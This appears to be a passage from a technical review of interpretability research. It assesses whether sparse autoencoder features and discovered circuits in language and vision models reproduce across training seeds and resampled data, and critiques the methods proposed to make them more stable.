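Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary at its original size. They pooled the features of several runs, removed any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated each remaining feature's reappearance probability. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs was enough to achieve this. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible features did worse than one trained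 from random weights for the same number of tokens.

On standard benchmarks the pooled SAE was about as good as an ordinary one. Its explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and its accuracy at finding a concept with one feature rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Its scores on two tests of targeted removal got slightly worse, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. The brief training made some of the chosen features less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction, since training moved features towards them even when it started from stable ones.

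### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single run which features would return. They used six statistics for each feature: how often it activates, how strongly it activates, how close its ten nearest neighbours are, how much it contributes to reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector and its encoder bias. For SAEs on Pythia 70M, a logistic regression on these statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 86.9% of the time (an AUROC of 0.869), compared with 61% for frequency alone.

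The classifier still needs labels from several runs for training, but it can then be reused. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, within about 0.01 of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's ranges, and 0.414, worse than guessing, without the rescaling. It also transferred poorly from short to long training. A version fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 at a billion.

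The task was easier than the one a researcher would face because Lim and colleagues left out features that came back in only one of the two other runs, and these are presumably the hardest to classify. In the GPT-2 experiment with 96 SAEs, more than a third of the features were neither stable nor unstable.

In their SAEs, the strongest predictor of whether a feature returned was how close its neighbours were, and the unstable features were the isolated ones. This complicates the idea of a shared subspace. If runs disagreed mainly because a crowded region can be divided up in many ways, features with close neighbours should return less often. False matches don't explain the result, because matched features activated together most consistently in the most crowded regions. The two findings are compatible, since a region of several hundred dimensions could contain isolated features that differ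 from run to run, but in that case the 20 features packed into a plane are a poor picture of what happens in a language model.

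## Methods that claim to make autoencoders agree

Selecting stable features after training does not make the training more stable. Several groups have instead changed how they train SAEs so that independent runs produce more similar dictionaries. Their agreement scores rose, but scores can also rise because every run had the same starting point or because only a few features remained. Interpreting the gains therefore requires knowing which random choices the researchers varied, whether reconstruction got worse, and whether the SAEs also got better at recovering known features.

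### Features built from data points

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known remedy. Features in an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, but an archetypal SAE requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This confines the features to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all such averages. The idea comes from archetypal analysis (Cutler and Breiman, 1994). Fel and colleagues argue that an unconstrained dictionary can contain directions unrelated to the data, so small changes in the data or the SAE's initial parameters can produce very different dictionaries.

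Learning a separate weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical. Fel and colleagues first ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters and returns the centre of each, and reduced the activations to 32,000 centres. With these centres as the rows of a matrix $C$, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ holds the averaging weights for one feature. The matrix $\Lambda$ lets each feature move a short distance, at most $\delta$, outside the hull. Training changes $W$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$. Fel and colleagues' main results come from the version with $\Lambda$, which they call "relaxed".

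They trained each kind of SAE four times on the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 features, and measured agreement with a metric that is essentially PW-MCC. The relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927, against 0.710 for ReLU/L1 and 0.542 for TopK. It explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%. Two older methods based on matrix factorization agreed about as well across runs (0.925 and 0.933), but they explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

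Fel and colleagues also tested whether the features were correct. The last layer of an image classifier has one direction for each class, and they measured how closely the best-matching feature lined up with each direction. With 32,000 features, the average for the ConvNeXt classifier rose from 0.17 with TopK to 0.56 with the loosest archetypal setting. With 512 features, the same setting did worse than TopK (0.12 against 0.17). They also made collages of four objects and measured how accurately a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 0.81 with TopK to 0.94.

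### Runs that began with the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the high agreement to initialisation. In the archetypal code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each feature starts exactly at one of the k-means centres. Every run used the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began, while the TopK SAEs in the comparison were initialised randomly.

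Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for the convergence of runs that start far apart. A shared start can produce stability without stabilization. Only convergence from different starts is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, so they recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training.

The test used Pythia 160M with 4,096 features and measured distance as one minus the mean maximum cosine. Two archetypal SAE runs shared the same centres, but each had its own random $W$ and $\Lambda$. They started about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart. In this test, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

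They also initialized an ordinary TopK SAE with k-means, without the constraint. The table gives the distance between two runs after Hungarian matching, so lower is better. The DINOv2 experiment follows Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which uses only images of rabbits.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
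| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The archetypal SAE agreed better across runs than TopK with a random start, as Fel and colleagues had found. TopK with the k-means start agreed better still and also reconstructed the activations better, so the constraint wasn't needed for the agreement. On Pythia, the archetypal SAE's advantage over TopK with a random start was only 0.03, too small to interpret from one pair of runs.

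This is strong evidence that the published comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence that the constraint never helps. Brzozowski and Chung used one layer of one language model and one class of images, and they didn't search over settings. They acknowledge that longer training could change the ranking. The random start may also have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If the random weights were spread over many of the 4,096 centres, every feature would have started near the centres' average.

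A more realistic test would run k-means separately for each SAE, with a new seed and a new sample of data, as two laboratories using the method independently would do. Fel and colleagues report a similar pattern of results when they changed 5% or 10% of the data, but this answers the objection only if they also recomputed the centres. They don't appear to have published a reply to the critique.

The critique also leaves open whether the constraint improves the features in other ways. A TopK SAE initialised with k-means centres might do equally well on the classifier and collage tests, but neither paper tested this. The k-means centres alone can't explain the collage result, since k-means scored 0.77 on that test, below TopK's 0.81.

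Part of the problem is that "a different seed" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Brzozowski and Chung list what three of them varied. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed, as did Song and colleagues. Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data but gave every archetypal dictionary the same start. The encoder's starting weights did vary in those runs, but they could affect the dictionary only through training.

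The same problem arises with Gemma Scope, whose shared seed may have helped Balagansky and colleagues match features between adjacent layers. Two SAEs of the same size with the same seed begin with the same dictionary, even if they are trained on different layers. Some features could match because they never moved far from a common starting direction. Repeating the matching with a different seed for each layer would show how much of the result depends on the shared seed.

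### When the activations aren't centred

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection is that a shared component along the mean activation inflates the cosine score. K-means centres have this component unless researchers subtract the mean first. Subtracting it reduced the average cosine between two centres from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia 160M, and from 0.298 to about zero on DINOv2.

Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but Fel and colleagues may have used other code to produce the numbers in their paper.

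The published results suggest that the archetypal features have a lot in common. Fel and colleagues report each dictionary's stable rank, which is its total squared length divided by the squared length along its strongest direction. The stable rank was 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 142 for TopK, so a single direction accounts for about 17% of the archetypal dictionary's squared length and less than 1% of the TopK dictionary's. Fel and colleagues count a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but a large shared component also raises the cosine between unrelated features.

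The missing centring can explain only a small part of the 0.927. With 2,000 features in 768 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated feature has a cosine of about 0.12. If 30% of every feature's squared length lay along the mean, that cosine would rise to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.38. The shared start is a much more important problem.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a remedy of their own, so the critics of archetypal SAEs also have a competing method. It concerns the relation between a feature's encoder vector $e$ and its decoder vector $d$. Suppose an activation contains only this feature, with strength $s$, so that it equals $s\,d$. Ignoring biases, the encoder computes

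$$e \cdot (s\,d) = s\,(e \cdot d)$$

It gets the right strength only if $e \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many features but near 0 for a substantial group. Features with a product near 1 were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE, with a correlation of 0.65.

Aligned training forces the product to equal 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector $z$, and the encoder vector is

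$$e = z + \frac{1 - z \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Taking the dot product with $d$ gives $z \cdot d + (1 - z \cdot d) = 1$ for any $z$. The encoder can still point partly away from the decoder. An older method, weight tying, makes the two vectors identical. Brzozowski and Chung found that it reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse, probably because a tied encoder vector can't be adjusted separately to avoid responding to similar features.

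They compared pairs of SAEs with different seeds on Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Aligned TopK SAEs were closer to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training, and the difference appeared early and grew. They had asked for this kind of evidence on archetypal SAEs. They show the gain as curves without stating its size, and they don't say whether the order of the data also changed.

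Aligned training didn't make reconstruction worse, and for ReLU SAEs it improved reconstruction on both language models tested, at all three dictionary sizes and all four sparsity levels. It also nearly eliminated dead features, which made up about 20% of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. Dead features lower the average match, so some of the gain in agreement could come from having more live features instead of more reproducible ones. Scoring live features separately would show how much.

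Brzozowski and Chung didn't test recovery of known features. Their closest test was a benchmark that uses a classifier trained to predict someone's profession, which has learned to rely partly on gender. Researchers delete the SAE features that seem to represent gender and check whether the classifier predicts profession correctly on balanced data. On Pythia 160M, aligned SAEs did better than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs did slightly better with about 110 or fewer active features, and aligned SAEs did better above that.

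### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Their SAEs for Pythia 70M keep decoder vectors at length one, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder weights. As reported earlier, the fraction of live features that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%, while about 90% of the dictionary died at the sparsity level they examined most closely. The mean maximum cosine similarity among live features rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

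The rule for counting a feature as live matters here. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, which also excludes features that activate but are badly aligned. They note that few features fall near this cutoff, so its exact value makes little difference.

They suspect that the penalty mostly works by reducing the dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones. This is plausible, since smaller dictionaries generally agree better in other experiments. But they didn't train the smaller SAE, so their results don't show that the penalty does more than find a suitable size.

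In their experiments on handwritten digits, starting each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and constraining the decoder raised the share of features with a decoder match from 4% to 48%, even with no penalty. Different runs still had different random starts. The strictly shared fraction rose only from 0% to 1.7%, so this brought decoder directions closer together without making whole features reproducible.

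All the comparisons use three seeds, but Jedryszek and Crook don't separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Regularization's effect on reconstruction is also hard to judge. Regularized SAEs were often among the best trade-offs on a standard benchmark, meaning no other setting beat them on every measure at once, but a setting can meet that standard and still reconstruct poorly.

Jedryszek and Crook tested steering but did not test against known features. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations and had a language model judge whether the text changed in the expected way. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, they could steer only with features that had a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 regularized features they sampled had none. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the success rate to 8%, not much better than without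 the penalty.

### Solving for each activation separately

An SAE's encoder has to estimate all the feature strengths in one step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suggest that errors in these estimates push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation $x$, it searches for the strengths $a$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\|x - Da - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

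where the columns of $D$ are the features and $b$ is a bias. The sum is an L1 penalty, which sets most strengths to zero but also makes the rest too small. ConSDL therefore keeps the features the search has selected and estimates their strengths again without the penalty. It then holds the strengths fixed and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

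Of the four remedies, ConSDL has the strongest test of recovery. Choi and colleagues generated data in 768 dimensions from between 3,072 and 12,288 known features, with about 60 active at a time. Some versions made all features equally common, and others made a few much more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. When features were equally common, TopK SAEs matched the true directions at 0.98 with 3,072 features but only 0.18 with 12,288, close to the chance level of about 0.14.

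They also kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and solved for the feature strengths again. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For the TopK SAE that had failed to find the features, it stayed at 0.02. Better strength estimates therefore can't repair a bad dictionary after training, and ConSDL uses them from the start of training.

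Choi and colleagues used real activations from two vision models and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Each of the three seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, which is a more demanding test than most. The mean matched cosine was 0.84, and the mean correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages for six other kinds of SAE.

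That average includes some weak competitors. Compared with the best competing method on each measure, ConSDL's gains were 1.9% in matched cosine and 13.3% in activation correlation, which measures whether matched features activate together. On Pythia 160M, its matched cosine was slightly below the best. Some other methods did badly on activation correlation, including an SAE designed for consistency that scored only 0.43 despite a matched cosine of 0.77.

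The choice of settings also favoured ConSDL somewhat. Among ConSDL settings near the target sparsity, Choi and colleagues chose the one with the highest product of matched cosine and usable features (neither dead nor duplicated). They chose settings for ReLU SAEs the same way, but for TopK SAEs the target sparsity determined $k$. In a check on one vision model, several other ConSDL settings also beat the best competitor, so the selection doesn't explain the whole gain.

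Duplicated features can inflate agreement too. Without the penalty on similar features, a ConSDL dictionary of 12,288 features on the vision model CLIP contained about 5,600 near-duplicates, and its matched cosine was 0.85. Removing the duplicates lowered this to 0.78, the same as the full method's score. If several copies of a feature appear in each run, every copy has a close match in the other run, which raises the average even though the runs agree on fewer distinct features.

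Reconstruction stayed close to that of the other SAEs. The main drawback is the extra computation. On Pythia 160M with the largest dictionary, training took about ten times as long per token as for TopK, and computing the strengths afterwards took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models. They also tried to include archetypal SAEs in the comparison but couldn't get results stable enough to report.

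### Agreement on the wrong directions

A method can give the same result on every run and still be wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and it gives essentially the same answer every time. Suppose the data contain two equally common features, 60 degrees apart, that never occur together. PCA returns the direction halfway between them and the direction perpendicular to that. When each direction is matched to a different true feature, the cosines are 0.87 and 0.5. Agreement between runs is 1 even though PCA recovers neither feature, so rerunning it would not reveal the mistake.

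In the results of Fel and colleagues, high agreement didn't guarantee better recovery. One matrix factorization method had the highest agreement of all on DINOv2, at 0.933, but scored only 0.76 at detecting the objects in collages. TopK scored 0.81 with much lower agreement. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and dictionary sizes.

Choi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their synthetic data, where agreement between dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features. They pooled easy and hard datasets, though, and an easy dataset raises both agreement and recovery. The correlation supports using agreement to compare methods that have to find the features from different starting points, but it doesn't show that a constraint that raises agreement on a given dataset also raises recovery.

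ConSDL penalizes similar features that are active together, which could create this problem. The penalty does little harm in the synthetic data, where the true features point in random directions and activate independently, but real concepts can be both similar and likely to occur together. On CLIP, five ConSDL features corresponded to a single "beer bottle" feature in a ReLU SAE. Choi and colleagues interpret the five as finer concepts, such as bottle necks and bubbles. They may be right, but the penalty could also have pushed related features apart in the same way in every run.

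The risk is greatest when the training objective rewards agreement directly. Jedryszek and Crook describe a method by Marks and colleagues that trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. The objective partly causes the agreement among those SAEs, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the features are real. A fairer test would train several groups of SAEs independently of one another and compare dictionaries across groups. The same caution applies to an SAE that starts from features pooled across runs, as in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, if every new run starts from the same pool.

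## Circuits rediscovered on resampled data

Most methods for finding circuits involve no training, so the same model, prompts and settings give the same circuit every time, apart from rounding error. The main source of chance variation is the sample of prompts, so Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, in which a researcher uses one sample to estimate the circuit for a whole population of prompts.

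Some studies use "seed" to mean the data sample. The five seeds in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) only select which prompts to use. An exception is *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which finds circuits in vision models with a search that has its own randomness. When two components are similar, the search may pick either one, and that difference can compound into a quite different circuit. Larger datasets still gave more stable circuits.

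### From scores to a circuit

The estimate starts with the activation swap described earlier, which gives each edge a score on each prompt. Let $x$ be a clean prompt and $x'$ its corrupted version. Let $M_e(x)$ be the activation that edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, and let $Y$ measure the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The score is the resulting change in $Y$:

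$$S_e(x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

The circuit typically consists of the edges whose average scores have the largest absolute values.

Exact scores take about two passes through the model per edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the score by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient of $Y$. This method scores every edge at once. EAP-IG refines it by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

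Méloux and colleagues computed exact and EAP scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of noise to the existing variation.

These figures describe single prompts, and an average over many prompts is much less noisy. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank edges with similar scores.

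### How a cutoff magnifies small differences

Suppose a researcher estimates the average scores of six edges from two samples of 100 prompts, and keeps the top four each time.

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The first circuit is A, B, C and D, and the second is A, B, E and F. They share two of six edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, although no score changed by more than 0.03. Changes of that size are ordinary when each sample has a standard error of 0.02, because the difference between two samples then has a standard error of about 0.028.

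More prompts would help if the true averages of C, D, E and F differ. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard errors, and with enough prompts the ranking would settle. If the four edges matter equally, no amount of data will settle it. Each circuit would then include two of the four at random, and the average overlap between circuits would be 0.62, even though A and B appear in every circuit.

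### Three models, three tasks and 100 datasets

In their main experiment, Méloux and colleagues measure this effect with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI, the "Mary and John" task described earlier), subject-verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than. In SVA, the model has to choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should give a later year.

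Besides the 100 bootstrap datasets, they tried paraphrased prompts and fresh datasets from the same source. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.799 for paraphrases and 0.790 for fresh datasets. Circuit error in the table below is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
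|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama, SVA | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama Instruct, SVA | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

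The perfect score for GPT-2 on SVA appears to come from a circuit with one edge, since nearly every setting tried on that task returned a single edge. Without that score, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. On the five combinations that have all three scores, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

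The bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because averages from two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as averages from two fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. The conditions probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. For Llama on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and only 0.15 with fresh datasets, a gap far too large for resampling alone to explain. The overlap of 0.561 is therefore a reasonable noise floor for those particular datasets, but it may be too pessimistic for larger ones.

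The circuits for Llama were usually less stable than those for GPT-2, and instruction tuning made little difference. Many of the Llama circuits also reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly. On SVA, the base Llama model's circuits overlapped by 0.66, about as much as GPT-2's did on IOI, but they disagreed with the full model on 80% of prompts. It isn't clear what overlap between small circuits means when they can't reproduce the behaviour.

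For GPT-2, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one value. This could happen if several distinct circuits fit the task equally well, or if a few borderline edges enter and leave the circuit together. Méloux and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Changing the settings, and the effect of circuit size

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the method. On Llama Instruct, they found circuits with seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. For Greater-Than, the overlap fell as low as 0.086 when they combined scores by taking the median instead of the sum and also changed how they corrupted activations. For IOI, it fell to 0.071 when they used an approximation that takes the gradient at only two points.

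These overlaps are low partly because the circuits are small and differ in size. The overlap of 0.086 is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The overlap of 0.071 is between circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. The IOI circuits in this comparison also included one with three edges and one with seven, whose overlap can't exceed 3/7, or 0.43.

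One of the Greater-Than results shows how misleading the overlap score can be. Changing only the corruption method reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 16, with an overlap of 0.57. That score is possible only if the larger circuit contained all 16 edges, so the circuits differed only in the larger one's 12 extra edges. It would help to report the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one contains, which is 100% here and 30% in the case with an overlap of 0.086.

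Mixing circuits of different sizes can reverse a conclusion about their stability. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components take part. Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the real circuits looked less stable. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component, so all large random circuits lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time for real circuits and 42% for random ones.

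In the same experiment, the prompt sample mattered least of all the choices. Holding it fixed lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59%. A researcher's choices can therefore matter far more than the noise floor, though this doesn't show that circuits from different samples agree, because every other setting still varied. *CIRCUS* (2026) suggests running many settings and reporting how often each edge appears, so that readers can separate edges that appear across settings from those that depend on one threshold.

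Circuits found under different settings seem to share a core of edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 on Greater-Than, they got 330 circuits that differed a lot from each other. But only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

### Better scores and exact patching

If noisy approximations cause much of the instability, better ones should reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a change to EAP-IG called CEAP. EAP-IG takes gradients at evenly spaced steps between the two prompts and weights them equally, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how far the edge's activation moves during that step.

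Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The gradient is 1 during the first step and 0 during the second, so the true effect on the output is 0.9. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient and gets 0.5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set, using four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. So some of the instability comes from the approximation and can be reduced.

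They ran each sentence template separately because different templates turned out to use different circuits. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement (SVA), the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between the groups. A dataset that mixes templates therefore gives a blend of circuits, and resampling it also changes the proportions. This seems to conflict with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The two results could be compatible if averaging over many prompts hides differences between individual prompts, or if the paraphrases didn't change the sentence structure much.

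Circuits found by exact patching are also unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, a method that patches edges one at a time and deletes those whose corruption hardly changes the output. They ran it on a task of continuing a repeated sequence of words, with three separate draws of sequences in each of several conditions. The mean overlap between circuits from different draws was 0.80 for Pythia 70M and 0.39 for Pythia 1.4B. The circuits kept about 31% and 3% of the edges, respectively, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.18 and 0.01. Chance therefore doesn't explain the decline with model size.

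The experiment is also a good example of how to use a noise floor. It tested whether a model handles rare and common words with different circuits, using conditions that differed in word frequency. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the same condition had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for circuits from different conditions. The gap of 0.02 was statistically distinguishable from zero, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC selected, but most of the difference between circuits from different conditions was noise. Without reruns in the same condition, the overlap of 0.37 would have looked like strong evidence for separate mechanisms.

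The unstable edges were mostly those that appeared in a single condition. Only 1–2% of these were found in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the edges found in every condition. In the models above 70M, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to those found in every condition, accuracy improved nearly as much on the other conditions as on the one the added edges came from.

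### Is an overlap of 0.8 a good bar?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They describe this as tentative and say that the field needs to discuss a principled threshold. Only one of the eight combinations in their own results meets this standard under the bootstrap, and its circuit appears to have a single edge.

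An overlap threshold of 0.8 is very strict for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge share six of their eight distinct edges, for an overlap of 0.75. Two circuits of equal size need at least nine edges each to differ by one edge and still reach 0.8. The threshold can be too lenient for large circuits, because random circuits that each keep 89% of the edges would reach it by chance. Few language-model circuits are that large, but some circuits in vision models keep 70% of the components, which gives a chance level of 0.54. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling, as in the calibration of CKA, would make circuits of different sizes easier to compare.

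Jaccard overlap ignores the edges' scores, so a circuit can also fail when only its weaker edges change, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. The circuits in *CircuitSteer* would fail, even though the steering vectors built from them barely changed. Feature overlap in those circuits was somewhat higher than edge overlap, at 0.86 for toxic text and 0.62 for sycophancy.

A mean can also hide the fact that there are two different circuits. If half of the datasets gave one circuit and half gave another, and the two had an overlap of 0.6, the mean would be about 0.8, right at the threshold. Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that a circuit works. With fresh datasets, Llama's SVA circuits had an overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

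The bootstrap is the most useful part of the proposal. Instead of a single pass or fail, a paper could report how often each edge appears, the sizes of the circuits, the chance level and the circuit error. Using more than 100 resampled datasets would make these numbers more precise, but it wouldn't measure how the circuit changes for templates that the original dataset lacks.

### Keeping only the edges that survive deletion

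*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds resampling into the search for circuits. The method works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as one vote on every component, which can be an edge or a neuron.

The method includes a component in the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and excludes it if more than a fraction $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out. With $\tau = 0.95$, the final circuit therefore omits a component that 80% of runs select. In the six-edge example, the method would include A and B and probably abstain on the other four edges.

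The votes also give a guarantee against changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the affected examples, and the algorithm sees no difference. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component with a share above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

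$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this is one edit. For $p = 0.99$, it is 59.

Anani and colleagues state that the circuit can't change within this radius, but their proof only guarantees that a component voted in won't be voted out by a majority. For example, the algorithm might always select a component from the original images but never select it when one particular new image is present. Adding that image is a single edit. The image survives deletion in 40% of the runs, so the component's share falls from 100% to 60%. The component keeps its majority, but 60% is below the 95% threshold, so the method abstains and the component drops out of the circuit.

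On IOI, IOI-Hard (a version with longer prompts) and Greater-Than, certified circuits for GPT-2 small matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges, respectively. In the vision model ResNet-101, the certified circuit for "digital watch" kept neurons that respond to dials, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Certified circuits also did better than a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves results beyond what averaging achieves. Reusing each image's scores keeps the computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

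The accuracy gains in vision are harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits scored 95%, ordinary circuits 83% and the full model 78%. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. Such a large gain may mean that removing the other neurons biases the model towards the circuit's class. Checking this would require images of other classes.

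### New data or only new random deletions?

*Certified Circuits* reports a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds and 100 ImageNet classes. Even in the ten least stable classes, every pair of runs had an overlap above 0.95. Anani and colleagues present this stability as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues documented.

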